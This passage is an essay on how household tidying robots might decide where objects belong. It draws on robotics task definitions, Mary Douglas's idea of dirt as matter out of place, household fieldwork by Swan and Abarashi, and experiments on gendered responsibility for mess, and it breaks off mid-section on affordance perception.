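# Whose order counts when household robots learn where things belong

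## What a tidying robot must decide, and for whom

A tidying robot picks up household objects and puts them where they belong, but people who share a home may disagree about where that is. *How mess becomes pollution* (Abarashi, 2026) describes a case from New Zealand. Hallie, a PhD student, wants her partner's coat in the closet, but he drops it on the sofa when he comes in and forgets about it. She also finds a basket of fruit and some laptop cords in the same room untidy, but she leaves them alone because the fruit is going to a friend's house and the cords will stay only until the couple finds a better apartment. With the coat, she cannot tell whether her partner will remember it in ten minutes or in three days.

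Abarashi interviewed only the main tidier in each household, the resident who puts most things away, so this account leaves out the partner's side. He may have forgotten the coat, or he may have left it where he would find it on his way out. A robot in that living room would have to decide whether the coat is out of place, where it should go if it is, and whose view counts. It could also leave the coat where it is, which is called abstention.

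### The task as roboticists define it

Robotics researchers call this kind of job rearrangement. Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, proposed it as a standard task for testing robots and simulated agents. The robot starts in a room in state *s*₀ and must bring it to a state *s*\* in *S*\*, the set of acceptable goal states. It learns about *S*\* only through a goal specification, *g* = φ(*s*₀, *S*\*), which is whatever somebody tells or shows it about the result they want.

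Batra and colleagues list five forms that *g* can take: coordinates for each object, a picture of the finished room, a sentence, a set of conditions such as "plate 1 is on table 1", or a period spent in the room while it is in the desired state, after which the instruction amounts to "make it like it was before". A sentence or a picture usually allows several end states, since a chair can stand to the right of a sofa in many positions. This causes little trouble in a simulation, because the experiment's designer knows *S*\* and scores the robot against it. A home has no such designer, so somebody has to take the picture, and whoever takes it also chooses the moment, which determines whether the goal includes a coat on the sofa. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a survey of the field two years later, still lists how to specify the goal state among the things that the general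 task leaves open.

Tidying does not require exact coordinates. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, define an arrangement as a set of object-surface pairs, *A* = {(*x*, *s*)}, where *x* is an object and *s* is the surface it rests on. The evening arrangement of Hallie's living room might include (coat, sofa), while the arrangement she wants would have (coat, closet) instead. The robot must get from the current arrangement, *A*_P, to a goal arrangement, *A*_G, by placing a set of objects that have no place yet. It may also have seen earlier arrangements of the same environment.

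The definition is easy to compute with, but it leaves out most of what bothered Hallie. A set of pairs doesn't record who put the coat down, whose coat it is or how long it will stay, so the pair (coat, sofa) is the same after five minutes and after three days. The formulation also treats objects already in the room as clues to the user's preferences, so a forgotten coat on the sofa would count as evidence that coats go on sofas.

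The goal arrangement in this research comes from one person, with no second person to object to it. Ramachandruni and Chernova hired online workers to arrange household objects in pictured environments such as a pantry, a fridge or a bedroom dresser. Each of the 72 people whose data they kept arranged six sets of objects in a single environment. The researchers then took one of the six arrangements as the target, removed some or all of its objects, and gave the computer model the other five as observations of that person's taste. Even one person's placements can vary, as in the study's illustration of a user who puts the peanut butter on different shelves at different times but ultimately prefers it beside the bread.

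Several systems in this field plan with language models. A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. A robot can give it a written list of objects and surfaces and read a placement from its reply. A vision-language model also takes pictures, so the robot can supply an image of the scene instead of a list. Ramachandruni and Chernova's system has a language model condense a user's past arrangements into a structured record of the acceptable places for each object, then choose places that also suit what is already on the shelves. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rate how suitable each location was for each object. These ratings give the robot an estimate of the common expectation, meaning the place where most people would expect to find an object.

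### Tidiness, clutter and cleanliness

Gollnhofer, Bhatnagar and Manke (2025), in *The Discomfort of Things! Tidying-up and Decluttering in Consumers' Homes*, studied people who had recently decluttered and concluded that homes have two kinds of disorder, untidiness, where things are in the wrong places, and clutter, where there are too many things. Quinn (2025), in *Home clutter and mental well-being*, describes clutter as possessions piling up until their number and organisation cause problems. A robot that can only change which surface each object is on can fix untidiness. It can also push clutter into cupboards, but the number of things stays the same until a resident decides to part with some.

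Cleanliness concerns dirt and germs. In its coverage of a Royal Society for Public Health report, the trade publication Cleaning Matters included a distinction between cleaning, which removes dirt and microbes, and hygiene, which means cleaning at the places and times that matter for stopping infection. A spotless kitchen can still be untidy, and tidying a kitchen does not make an unsafe chopping board safe. Batra and colleagues left liquids and cloth out of their framework, so neither wiping a counter nor hanging up a coat is strictly rearrangement in their sense, though later work on tidying robots includes clothes.

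The boundary between the dirty and the untidy is less firm than this suggests. The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that ordinary ideas of dirt mix care for hygiene with respect for conventions. In *Purity and Danger*, Douglas (1966) wrote that if we take away what we know about germs, we are left with the old definition of dirt as "matter out of place". (*The Theory of Dirt*, a summary of her work, traces the earliest known version of the phrase to a speech by Lord Palmerston in 1853.) The definition requires a set of ordered relations and a breach of that order. Shoes are not dirty in themselves, but it is dirty to put them on the dining table. Her other examples include "clothing lying on chairs", which is close to Hallie's complaint.

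If disorder is a breach of an order, nothing is out of place until someone has a scheme of places. Douglas describes a bathroom that the owners of an old house had made by putting a door at each end of a back corridor. They kept it spotlessly clean but left the books, the gardening tools and the row of gumboots where they had always been. All of this made sense in a back corridor, but in a bathroom she found that it "destroyed repose". Every object was still on the same surface, but the arrangement had become disorderly because the room was now classified as a bathroom. A robot therefore needs a classification as well as an arrangement to recognise disorder, and a shared home may have more than one classification. Douglas knew this from her own marriage. In her acknowledgements she credits her husband, who tolerated far less dirt than she did, with forcing her to take a stand on the relativity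 of dirt.

Relative does not have to mean private. Douglas held that people receive much of their classification from others, and that a culture's public categories are harder to revise than one person's. If she is right, a robot that knew the culture might need to know little about the residents. The study by Fashae and colleagues gives some idea of how far that would go. They asked 63 people to place the same objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then compared every pair of participants by the Jaccard index, the number of placements two people share divided by the number of distinct placements that either of them made:

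*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The index is 1 for identical arrangements and 0 for arrangements with nothing in common. The average was 0.27, with 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room. If two people each place ten objects, an index of 0.27 means they agree on about four. The participants were strangers arranging pictures of rooms they did not live in, and people who live together may well have come to agree more. Still, shared culture did not determine most of the placements, and it determined fewer in the living room, where the coat is.

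Abarashi qualifies Douglas's account, in which anything out of place offends. Hallie considers the cords untidy but puts up with them. Later researchers therefore reserve "symbolic pollution" for disorder that a person experiences as wrong and feels bound to put right. A robot with a perfect map of where Hallie thinks everything belongs would still need to find out which misplaced things she wants moved today.

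### What residents prefer, what they do and what they have agreed

Suppose the robot watches the living room for a month and finds the coat in the closet most mornings. Its record of arrangements would look the same whether the partner likes the coat there, he hangs it up without thinking, the couple agreed on the closet after an argument, or Hallie moves it every night after he has gone to bed.

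A preference is what a resident would choose, a habit is what a resident regularly does, and an agreement is what the residents have accepted as binding on one another, even if they never said it aloud. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning. Nearly everyone does it, but nobody does it because others do, so it is a shared habit and not a shared rule. The entry also warns against equating a norm with beliefs about what people ought to do. Hallie's conviction that coats belong in closets is such a belief, and it does not bind her partner.

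The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and think others believe it ought to be followed. Without these expectations, the behaviour should lapse. *Norms in the Wild*, a review of her book of that name in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that some common patterns arise instead because people want to act that way whatever anyone else does. This suggests a test for the coat. If Hallie went away for a month and the coat ended up back on the sofa, her partner had been hanging it up because of her. If it stayed in the closet, he prefers it there or has the habit. A robot that only ever sees the couple at home together cannot make this comparison, and would do better to ask.

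Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, also describes an ingrained human tendency to move from what is to what ought to be. A robot that takes the usual arrangement as its goal is built to do the same. This can be harmless when one person lives alone and likes the way things are, but in a shared home it makes everyone follow the arrangement of whoever tidied last.

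### Safety is a separate matter

Some placements are wrong whatever the residents like. Fashae and colleagues give the example of storing cleaning chemicals near food, and observe that basic rules against such placements are more standard than aesthetic taste. They asked participants to rate four considerations behind their placements: whether things fit the space, whether frequently used things were easy to reach, whether related things stood together, and whether other people would expect to find them there. Ratings on the first three predicted how satisfied people were with their arrangements. Ratings on the fourth, which also covers safety and hygiene, did not reliably predict satisfaction on their own (odds ratio 1.62, *p* = 0.10). The researchers suggest that people use the fourth consideration to rule out unacceptable places, then use the other three to choose among the rest.

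That reading is plausible, but their own planning program instead scores an arrangement by a weighted sum of the four considerations, with weights from each participant's questionnaire. One participant's weights were 0.08 for common expectation and 0.40 for convenience. With weights like these, a convenient spot for the bleach beside the flour could outscore a safe one. To act as a filter, safety has to rule out arrangements before the robot scores the rest by anyone's preferences.

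### Whose order

Once the unsafe places are gone, the coat may still go to the closet or stay on the sofa. A robot could take its order from any of these:

- Most people. The robot puts the coat where people in general would expect to find one, whoever happens to live there.
- The account holder, the person who set up the robot and controls its settings. If that is Hallie, the coat goes to the closet. If it is her partner, it may stay on the sofa.
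- The owner of the object. It is the partner's coat, so his wishes settle the matter, even though the sofa belongs to a shared space that both of them use.
- Everyone, combined. The robot estimates what each resident wants and applies an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several preferences into one decision. It might count votes, or weigh how much the coat bothers Hallie against how much the closet bothers her partner.
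- Whatever the residents settle among themselves. The robot carries out their agreement, and somebody has to choose a fallback for the times when they reach none.

The last answer resembles one given in the general debate about what AI systems should aim at. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, negotiated and agreed on by everyone with a stake, rather than the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity at large. The paper discusses AI systems in general, and a negotiation between a couple on a sofa is much smaller than the kind it describes.

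Several kinds of research bear on the choice among these answers. Researchers have studied how residents keep and dispute order in their homes, and have used surveys and experiments to measure who notices mess and who gets blamed for it. Psychologists have tested what strangers can infer about people from their rooms. Robot-learning datasets show how well a machine can predict where one person will put things, and related studies examine when it should ask or abstain. Formal theory covers what any rule for combining preferences can and cannot achieve. The closest parallels to the robot's situation are tests of AI agents with several users and the experience of households that already live with automated devices.

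## Fieldwork on how households keep and dispute order

A robot that follows what residents have agreed about where things belong first has to learn what they agreed. Few households write this down, and most people find it hard to describe their own tidying in general terms. Researchers have therefore visited homes, or asked people to photograph them, and talked with residents about particular shelves, drawers and piles.

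For *Artful Systems*, Swan (2010) visited twelve families over about two years, eleven in London and one in Cambridge, to find out how they organised their homes. She filmed, took photographs, joined in with dinner preparation and the school run, and let the families bring up the topics. She began to study clutter because one mother, when asked about the things on her fridge door, started talking about the bowls where she kept everything else. Her analysis of clutter is based on three mothers, Nicola, Emma and Olivia. Swan had published part of this work with Alex Taylor and Richard Harper in 2008.

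Other researchers have used photographs. In *Home Sweet Messy Home*, Dion, Sabri and Guillard (2014) asked people to photograph organised and disorganised parts of their homes, then questioned them about the pictures to find out which mess they could tolerate. Abarashi, whose interview with Hallie is the source of the coat-on-the-sofa example, used a similar method with 22 people in New Zealand. Each had two weeks to photograph five tidy spaces and five messy ones, with no instructions about which rooms or objects to show. In online interviews of 50 to 95 minutes, participants labelled every picture "tidy" or "messy" and explained why.

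### Systems that nobody explains

Nicola keeps three stacks of bowls near the worktops in her open-plan kitchen. They hold sunblock, cheque stubs, door locks, mobile phones and similar things, though a visitor would assume that she serves food in them. She never planned it that way. Her husband knows that batteries go in one bowl, keys in another and unsorted paperwork on a certain pile, although, she told Swan, "it's never talked about". Their two sons rarely put anything in the bowls, but they know where to look for batteries.

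A robot working from the common expectation would probably empty the bowls and stack them in a cupboard. One that watched the family for a few weeks could learn the system much as the husband did, but it still would not know whether he agrees with the system. Nicola described the bowls as her own systems, which had become the home's.

Some household rules are explicit. In another of Swan's families, Luci keeps a shared notebook at one end of the kitchen table. Anyone may finish any food in the house if they write it on the shopping list. She introduced the rule because she was annoyed that the others seemed to expect her to monitor what everyone ate. Her sons also use the list to request things they would like, but Luci decides what to buy and refuses their requests for meat because the household is vegetarian.

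Even explicit rules need not form one consistent scheme. Dion and colleagues interviewed some people who put all toys in a single box and others who gave each kind of toy its own. They concluded that people build domestic order out of many small practices that coexist without necessarily forming a hierarchy. This makes it risky for a robot to generalise. For example, the fact that a family keeps Lego apart from other toys is weak evidence of how finely it sorts its crayons.

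Households also keep acquiring things that fit no existing rule. Dion and colleagues found that people respond by changing the rule or by putting up with the breach. Both responses look the same in a record of where things are kept. A toy that has sat on the bookshelf for a week may be out of place but tolerated, or the household may have started to allow toys there.

The other mothers thought of Olivia as tidy, and one told Swan she would bet Olivia had no clutter at all. But when Swan held up two identical broken key rings, souvenirs of a trip to Italy, Olivia had trouble deciding where they went. She thought first of her jar for broken things, but they were too big for it, and then of the bin. Things to do with keys belonged in a drawer across the kitchen, but she put the key rings in a drawer of pens because it also held a ring she might one day use to mend them. If a robot had asked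 her where they went, her answer would have depended on when it asked. Seeing them among the pens would not have told the robot that she had put them there for a repair she might never make.

### Containers for unsorted things

Emma's kitchen has a junk drawer with a broken front. It holds string, spare plugs, sunglasses and bicycle lights, among other things. She told Swan that she uses it for things she would like to throw away but feels she can't, and for small, useful things, such as tape measures and paper clips, that should have a home but don't. As she emptied it, she also found dice that belonged in a bag upstairs and Lego that belonged in the Lego box.

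A tidying robot could take the dice upstairs without upsetting anyone. The paper clips would be harder, since Emma hasn't decided where they should go. The drawer exists so that she doesn't have to decide about the things she half wants to throw away. A wooden apple that came with the family car as an air freshener smelled horrible but stayed because the children had found it exciting. Some cards from a Harry Potter film had once been "terribly precious", but Emma put them straight on the rubbish pile when she found them again.

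The drawer held part of a torn trading card. Emma's sons sometimes tore up each other's cards when they fought, and she would promise to mend the card, knowing she couldn't. She put it in the drawer and waited until the boys forgot about it. A robot that returned the torn card to its owner's collection would have classified it correctly, but might have restarted the fight.

Things left in view can have a purpose too. Nicola dislikes piles, but she makes them deliberately because a visible pile annoys her until she deals with it, whereas she would forget about a file. Another mother, Jenny, came home with a school letter about a swimming gala that began at 8.30 the next morning. She put it on the sideboard where she keeps paperwork that needs action, and went back to read it twice while making tea. Then she fetched her husband's work diary and arranged for him to take their daughter. Seeing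 the letter on the sideboard reminded her that the matter was still open, and filing it would have made the room tidier but removed that reminder.

A home can have clear surfaces even when some objects have no settled place. Olivia's drawers had trays and dividers for table mats, stationery and sewing things, but one contained a tub of keys to locks she could not identify. She kept them there "because that's where they go". A glass ball from a garden swing lay under the keys, useless but too beautiful to throw away. She had put a bottle of homeopathic drops, a present from her daughter, in a corner behind the wine glasses because she could not stand to see it lying about, but she admitted that this might not be the right place. A robot that took a photograph of her kitchen as its goal would learn to keep the surfaces clear, but not where anything should go instead.

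Swan argues from these containers that deciding where things go, including which things may stay undecided, is part of how people make a place their home, so designers should be wary of technology that promises to do all the classifying for them. Her families support the claim that household order is personal. They offer less support for the idea that residents would miss the work, since Nicola found her piles annoying and none of the families could hand the job to a machine that fetched and carried. People might gladly give up the carrying and still want to make the decisions. A robot could leave Emma's drawer alone without understanding it, as long as someone told it which containers not to touch.

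### How long mess may stay out

Abarashi set out to explain when tolerated disorder turns into symbolic pollution. Part of the explanation is perceived control, a person's sense that they can manage their home and predict what will happen in it. Disorder becomes hard to tolerate once it disrupts a routine or nobody can tell when it will end.

People sometimes tidy because clutter has built up. Abby, a lecturer, tidies her kitchen counter two or three times a week, or once a week when she has deadlines, but does it straight away if it gets too crowded. Jessie lets her pantry go until she has to dig through it for something to put in her daughter's lunchbox. According to Abarashi, Dion and colleagues had already seen people tolerate small breaches that would take too much effort to put right, until the mess grew into a crisis. Dion and colleagues add that the danger people see in breaking a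 tidiness rule depends on the situation, so they sometimes break it and sometimes keep it.

Time matters even when nothing piles up. Hallie could put up with the cords, even though they would be out far longer than the coat, because she had a time frame in mind for them. A robot that put away whatever had been out longest would remove the cords and leave the coat on the sofa.

For Lesley, another of Abarashi's informants, it matters how long things are left out. Her partner fills in paperwork at the dining table, and the papers start to bother her after a couple of days. He has an office where he could keep them, but she does not tell him they bother her and puts them away herself.

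Ruby's case is less clear. Her husband leaves hair ties on the yoga mat, the bench and the bed. Abarashi attributes her annoyance to how unpredictably they turn up, and rules out accumulation. But Ruby also says that hair ties appear on every surface as the week goes on, which sounds like accumulation. If the number of hair ties annoys her, a robot might only need to collect them once a week, but if she minds never knowing where the next one will appear, a weekly collection would leave the problem unsolved on the other six days.

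The coat may bother Hallie partly because she doesn't know when her partner will wear it. He might already plan to wear it in an hour. If a robot could ask him and tell her, she might be content to leave the coat where it was. She might also still want it in the closet, and it is unclear from the interview which she would prefer.

### Working spaces and display spaces

Mabel's husband David sometimes puts his keys, cards or ring on the top shelf of their bookshelf, next to a plant. Mabel quickly moves them to the dining table. She told Abarashi that the bookshelf displays photographs and wedding gifts and should stay predictable. She said the table is in constant use for meals, dishes and other things.

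In the notation of object-surface pairs, Mabel has replaced (keys, bookshelf) with (keys, table). She wants the keys off the shelf, and a stray object does no harm on the dining table, but she doesn't say that keys belong there. A robot that gave each object a correct location could easily miss this, because her rule is only about the shelf.

Abarashi uses the term "symbolic elasticity" for how much disorder a space can absorb without losing its meaning for the people who live there. Display spaces, such as guest rooms and decorative shelves, can absorb very little, while working spaces can absorb a good deal. Jean shares an office and sitting area full of books, plants, a computer and a ukulele, and describes it as a room with many purposes. Jessie eventually sorts out her pantry, but she considers it "pretty much useless" to tidy the corner where everyone charges their devices, because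 someone will take something and put it back differently.

People can tolerate more mess on the same surface at some hours than at others. Leo, who lives with his partner and two children, doesn't put much effort into tidying the kitchen after a weekend breakfast, because the others will soon use it again. He does tidy before the family moves to the lounge to watch television, because the kitchen will then stay clean all evening. The dishes on the counter may be identical at both times, so a robot copying him would have to predict what the household is about to do.

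Abarashi reads this as a change in the kitchen's elasticity as it passes from active use to rest. Leo himself explains it mostly in terms of effort, saying that he tidies when the result will last. If effort is the reason, his tolerance could change once a robot did the work, because tidying three times in a morning would take no effort on his part. The people whom Dion and colleagues studied also tolerated mess partly because of the effort of dealing with it. The thresholds researchers observe where people do their own tidying may therefore be a poor guide to what the same people would want from a machine. Other reasons would still apply if a robot did the tidying. Mabel objects to keys on her bookshelf no matter who moves them, and a robot clearing the counter while Leo's family was still making breakfast would be in the way.

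### Whose order gives way

Abarashi also found that people tolerate disorder for the sake of those they live with. They accept it when it makes another person comfortable, encourages a child or prevents a quarrel, but stop when it causes conflict or embarrasses the family in front of others.

Alice would like only a board on her kitchen counter. Her husband Liam does the cooking and keeps olives and spices in one corner, within reach of the stove, so she has "compromised in the middle". Mary has a similar arrangement with her husband, who says the spices need to be out for cooking, but she sometimes puts them in the pantry when guests are coming. A robot that learned one fixed place for the spices would do well in Alice's kitchen but fail in Mary's when she wants them put away for guests. It would also need to know whether Mary's husband accepts this exception, which she does not say.

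Leo's daughter left her jumper on the back of a dining chair. It belonged in her room, but she usually threw it on the floor, so Leo saw the chair as an improvement. He left it there because he did not want her to see him move it and conclude that she had done a bad job. A robot that carried the jumper to her room would have put it in the right place but given her that impression. Leo has in effect given the children authority over their own room, within limits. He tolerates almost anything there until somebody steps on Lego or one child's things get into the other's zone.

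Something similar happened in Olivia's house, where her husband David had caused friction in their marriage by ignoring the family diary. One day he put up a leaflet on the fridge about an event he planned to attend. It was on the wrong side by Olivia's scheme, but she told Swan that at least he had put it somewhere, and she saw it as an attempt to join in. The misplaced leaflet mattered to Olivia, as the jumper did to Leo, because of who had put it there.

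The clearest dispute in Abarashi's study is over Dina's bookshelf. Her husband complains that she puts only what she wants on it, and he wants room for his things too. His complaint is about who decides what goes there. Dina does not like him to think of her as dominant, so she sometimes gives up and tells him to put whatever he likes on the shelf. A robot trained on the shelf as it was before he complained would have learned Dina's taste and moved his belongings elsewhere, and learning her taste more accurately would have given him more reason to complain.

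Abarashi describes such cases as disorder that families negotiate together, but the spices are untidy by Alice's standard. Liam may think that they are where they belong and that a bare counter would be a badly organised kitchen. Calling Alice's acceptance of the spices "tolerance" treats her standard as the household's. Because Abarashi recruited main tidiers, the study shows when they give way, which is only part of how a household reaches agreement.

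Mary and Dina report what their husbands said to them, and Alice speaks of a compromise, but in several cases no negotiation appears. Lesley puts her partner's papers away without telling him, and Mabel moves David's keys without mentioning any conversation about it. Tidying silently keeps the peace, but Lesley's partner cannot respond to an objection he has not heard, and she may not know why he leaves the papers on the table. He may be careless, or he may leave them there to remind himself that something is unfinished, as Jenny does with a letter on the sideboard.

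A robot could take over this work from Lesley and do it more thoroughly. When papers disappeared from the table, her partner could still suspect her and ask her about it. If the robot had moved them, he would also have to find out whether it was following her instructions, copying her past behaviour or applying a general rule about paper on dining tables.

Shared records make the difference in power easier to see, but they do not remove it. Mandy, a mother of three in Swan's study, keeps a family chart on the side of the fridge, where everyone who can write may add their plans. Her husband enters his fishing trips, and she occasionally crosses one out "if I find something better to do". Swan cautions against reading this as tyranny, since Mandy is enthusiastic about his fishing, and interprets the crossing-out as a way of weighing one person's plans against the family's. Mandy's husband can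 see on the chart that his trip has been crossed out, but Lesley's partner has no similar way to see what has happened to his papers.

People may bring their standards with them from an earlier home. The French sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann studied couples through their laundry, in a book translated into English as *Dirty Linen*. The Independent reported that he did so because people are more likely to reveal how they really deal with each other when asked about chores than when asked directly about their feelings. Salon's *City of Light (and laundry)* (1998), by a writer who had laundry quarrels in her own marriage, compared laundry in Kaufmann's account to a dipstick for the issues that divide couples.

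According to The Independent, Kaufmann found that men who feel their partners' standards fall short of their mothers' usually end up back in the family home, and that couples who do their washing separately are heading for a separation. Interviews with couples are weak evidence for such firm predictions. The comparison with a mother is still useful because it means that a standard applied in a home may come from someone who has never lived there. Whether or not separate washing predicts a separation, it lets each partner keep their own standard. A robot could easily fold each partner's shirts differently, but it could not follow two conflicting standards about leaving coats on a shared sofa.

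Repetition can then turn one person's standard into the household's. If Lesley always clears the table before her partner notices that his papers are a problem, he has no chance to learn her limit or argue with it, and after some years both may regard a clear table as how their home is. Nicola described this result when she remarked that her systems had become the home's systems. A robot that arrived at that point would help maintain a standard that only one resident had chosen.

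### Who was interviewed

The 22 homes in Abarashi's study contain 54 people, according to the household sizes given for each informant. Abarashi heard only from the main tidier in each home, so the other 32 people, including eleven dependent children, never spoke for themselves. Liam, David and Leo's daughter appear only in the words of the person who tidies around them. Abarashi defends this choice by arguing that researchers can learn about relations within a family from one person's account. That is reasonable if the question is how main tidiers understand their homes, but such an account cannot show whether Liam thinks that he and Alice have compromised.

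The sample is narrow in other ways. Abarashi advertised first on LinkedIn, and ten of the 22 informants were academics or doctoral students. All 22 lived in New Zealand, and one lived alone, although Abarashi was looking for people in shared homes. Interviews about photographs also capture what people say about their tidying, which may differ from what they do. Abarashi acknowledges several of these limits and suggests interviewing more than one member of each household or having people keep diaries over a longer period.

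Swan came closer to hearing from everyone. Fathers, children, grandparents and neighbours took part in her fieldwork, and she spent long enough in the homes to notice people doing things that contradicted what they had told her. Acquaintances were guarded about their housekeeping, so she asked two close friends, who were more open and didn't mind her staying for hours. But when she turned to clutter, she again relied on what three mothers told her. For example, the claim that Nicola's husband and sons understand the bowls comes only from Nicola.

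Swan refuses to generalise from twelve families. She joked that her research should carry a warning, like a packet of cigarettes, that it only describes what a few families do. She reports that mothers did most of the organising, but only as a finding about the homes she observed. Neither her study nor Abarashi's can establish how common silent tidying is, or how often the main tidier's standard prevails.

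Interviewing people in their own homes reveals reasons for their arrangements that photographs don't show. For *Domestic Practices of Clutter and Hoarding*, Hall (2026) carried out 17 in-home interviews, using guided tours and conversations about particular objects. She argues that clutter results from having to balance many everyday practices, not from a fault in the owner, under constraints that include disability, mental health, stage of life and available space. Someone might keep pans on the counter, for example, because the cupboard is too low to reach. A robot that inferred preferences from arrangements would mistake this for a preference, even in a home with one resident.

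The photographic method would work better in a shared home if each person took and labelled their own pictures. If Liam had taken his own ten pictures of the kitchen and labelled them without seeing Alice's, the two sets would show whether the couple disagreed about the spices or whether only Alice had ever thought of them as mess. Any children could do the same with a phone.

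## Surveys and experiments on who notices, clears and is blamed for mess

Liam may leave the spices on the counter because he thinks they belong there, because he doesn't notice them, or because he notices them but assumes that putting them away is Alice's job. Sociologists have tried to separate these explanations by showing strangers the same room and varying who they are told lives there.

One of these experiments began as a couple's argument. In *I still don't think you need to vacuum every week*, the political scientist Kevin Munger recalls telling his partner, the sociologist Léa Pessin, that they simply preferred different levels of tidiness. He reasoned that if she wanted the place extremely clean, she should do the extra work herself. Pessin replied that his supposedly personal preference came from what society expects of men and women at home.

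### John's room and Jennifer's room

Pessin and Munger modelled their experiment on an earlier one. In *Good Housekeeping, Great Expectations*, Thébaud, Kornrich and Ruppanner (2021) asked 327 men and 295 women to assess one photograph each of a small living room and kitchen. Some saw dirty dishes on the counter and clothes strewn about, while others saw a much tidier version of the same room. The researchers also told participants, at random, that the room was either John's or Jennifer's.

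Men and women gave similar ratings of how messy the room was and how urgently it needed cleaning. Participants then rated the occupant's character and guessed how relatives, bosses and friends would react on an unexpected visit. They also judged how much responsibility the occupant would bear for housework in three situations: working full time and living alone, working full time with a spouse and children, and staying at home as a married parent.

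Participants of both sexes judged the tidier room less clean when they thought it was Jennifer's rather than John's, and they expected visitors to disapprove more. They also assigned Jennifer more responsibility for housework than John, especially when the occupant was a parent with a full-time job and a spouse.

In the messy room, the name had smaller and less consistent effects. Participants rated John's character worse than Jennifer's, which fits the stereotype that men are lazy, but they did not expect visitors to judge him more harshly. *Men do see the mess* (2019), Thébaud's summary for general readers, concludes that women "get penalized more often for clutter than men do". The experiment supports a narrower claim, because Jennifer was penalized most clearly when the room was already fairly tidy. Hallie's living room, with one coat on the sofa, is more like that room than like the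 one with dirty dishes.

### A larger test with generated images

Pessin and Munger (2026), in *Beyond Text*, ran their version with 2,994 people in the United States. Each person judged five rooms, for a total of 14,970 judgements. The researchers created the room images with an image generator, varying whether the room was tidy, whether it was a kitchen or a living room, how expensive the furniture looked and whether the mess came from adults or children. A generated portrait showed the occupant. Participants first rated the mess and predicted a visitor's opinion. They then read whether the occupant and the occupant's spouse worked full time, were unemployed or looked after the home, and said who was primarily responsible for cleaning the room.

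Men and women again rated the mess alike. But participants did not rate women's rooms as messier than men's, and they did not expect visitors to judge women more harshly. Munger writes that he and Pessin do not mean to overturn the earlier result about visitors, though it now looks less robust than the others. They suggest that a first name may call up more stereotypes than a face does, and the occupant's sex may have been less noticeable among so many varying details.

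The tidy rooms may also have mattered. Participants rated their messiness at an average of 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, which left almost nothing to criticise. Thébaud and colleagues describe their own tidier room as only "relatively clean", so participants who held women to a stricter standard could still find fault with it.

The finding about responsibility held up. On a five-point scale, participants assigned women about a quarter of a point more responsibility for cleaning than men, and people with full-time jobs about one point less than those without. When only one spouse worked full time, participants assigned more of the cleaning to the other spouse, regardless of sex. Most of the extra responsibility assigned to women came from couples in which both spouses worked full time. Female participants assigned more of it to women than male participants did, but Pessin and Munger had not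 planned that comparison and call the result tentative.

It is less clear what participants meant by "responsible". They were asked who they thought was primarily responsible for cleaning the room, and someone could answer by guessing who does the work, without believing that she should. Auspurg and Düval (2024), in *Housework as a Woman's Job?*, found a related problem in Germany. About 1,200 people rated the appropriate division of housework in some 3,700 hypothetical couples, and the researchers gradually added details about the partners' jobs that could override what respondents had assumed about men's and women's positions at work. Pessin and Munger told participants whether each spouse worked full time but not what they earned, so some may have pictured a husband with the better-paid job.

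*When Gender Kicks In*, a Dutch experiment, described couples in which both partners had jobs and asked respondents who should do various chores. Respondents thought the partner working from home should do them, and felt this more strongly when that partner was a man. When neither partner worked from home, the difference between the sexes disappeared. This suggests that people don't always hold the woman responsible.

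### Hours of housework

Time diaries record what people do rather than what they think is fair. Yarborough's *The Tidiness Double Standard* gives figures from the US Department of Labor's 2024 time-use survey. On an average day, 87% of women and 74% of men did some household activity. Among those who did any, women spent an average of 2.7 hours on it and men 2.3 hours. Averaged over everyone, including those who did none that day, this comes to about 2 hours 20 minutes for women and 1 hour 40 minutes for men.

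Household activities include cooking, lawn care and household management, and the differences are larger for some tasks than for the total. Pessin and Munger cite a 2025 study by Milkie and colleagues, which found that married women in the United States still spend more than twice as much time as men on cleaning and laundry. In many of these homes, a robot that learned from whoever handled the objects would therefore learn mostly from the wife. It is unclear from the hours whether she likes the result or would do less if someone else did more.

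### The work of noticing

Diaries also miss work that people do in their heads. Daminger (2019), in *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor*, calls this cognitive labour and divides it into four activities: anticipating a need, identifying ways to meet it, deciding among them and monitoring the result. If coats keep landing on the sofa, for example, someone has to realise that the hall needs hooks, look for suitable ones, choose a set and check whether the coats have moved.

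Daminger interviewed both members of 35 couples, all college-educated married parents of young children. Before the interview, each person logged every decision they made in 24 hours, except those about paid work. In Behavioral Scientist, Daminger reports that the woman did more cognitive labour in 26 of the 32 different-sex couples. Women were especially likely to take the lead in anticipating and monitoring. Couples shared the work of identifying options more often and usually made decisions together.

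Kara and Joel, for example, both worked full time as consultants. Kara started planning their son's first birthday party, searched online, listed what they needed and took her preferred options to Joel. She called the planning collaborative, but Joel had a say only after she had noticed that there was something to decide and narrowed down the choices. Daminger suggests that men may get some of the power that comes with deciding, and credit for taking part, without doing the preparation.

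Her 2025 book, *What's on Her Mind*, draws on interviews with a larger group of 76 different-gender couples and 18 LGBTQ couples, according to the review *In Families, Women Still Do Most of the Cognitive Work*. Christianity Today (2025) reports that the woman did most of the cognitive labour in about four in five of the heterosexual couples. Even among women in a stronger economic position than their partners, 63% did most of it. In most of the couples where the woman did more of the cognitive labour, she also did more of the physical work, so she was not doing it in exchange for fewer chores.

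Partners may disagree about who does what. Yarborough cites a study in which mothers took on 71% of mental tasks and fathers 45%. These figures add up to 116%, so either the parents duplicated some of the work or at least one of them overstated their share. A robot that asked each parent who keeps the home in order might get conflicting answers, even if both parents were sincere.

### Whether the less tidy partner sees the mess

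The experiments count against the idea that men cannot see mess. In *Gendered affordance perception and unequal domestic labour*, the philosophers Tom McClelland and Paulina Sliwa propose a subtler difference to explain why women still do more at home and why their partners so often fail to realise it. They use the psychological idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that a person perceives in an object. An apple, for example, looks edible as well as red.

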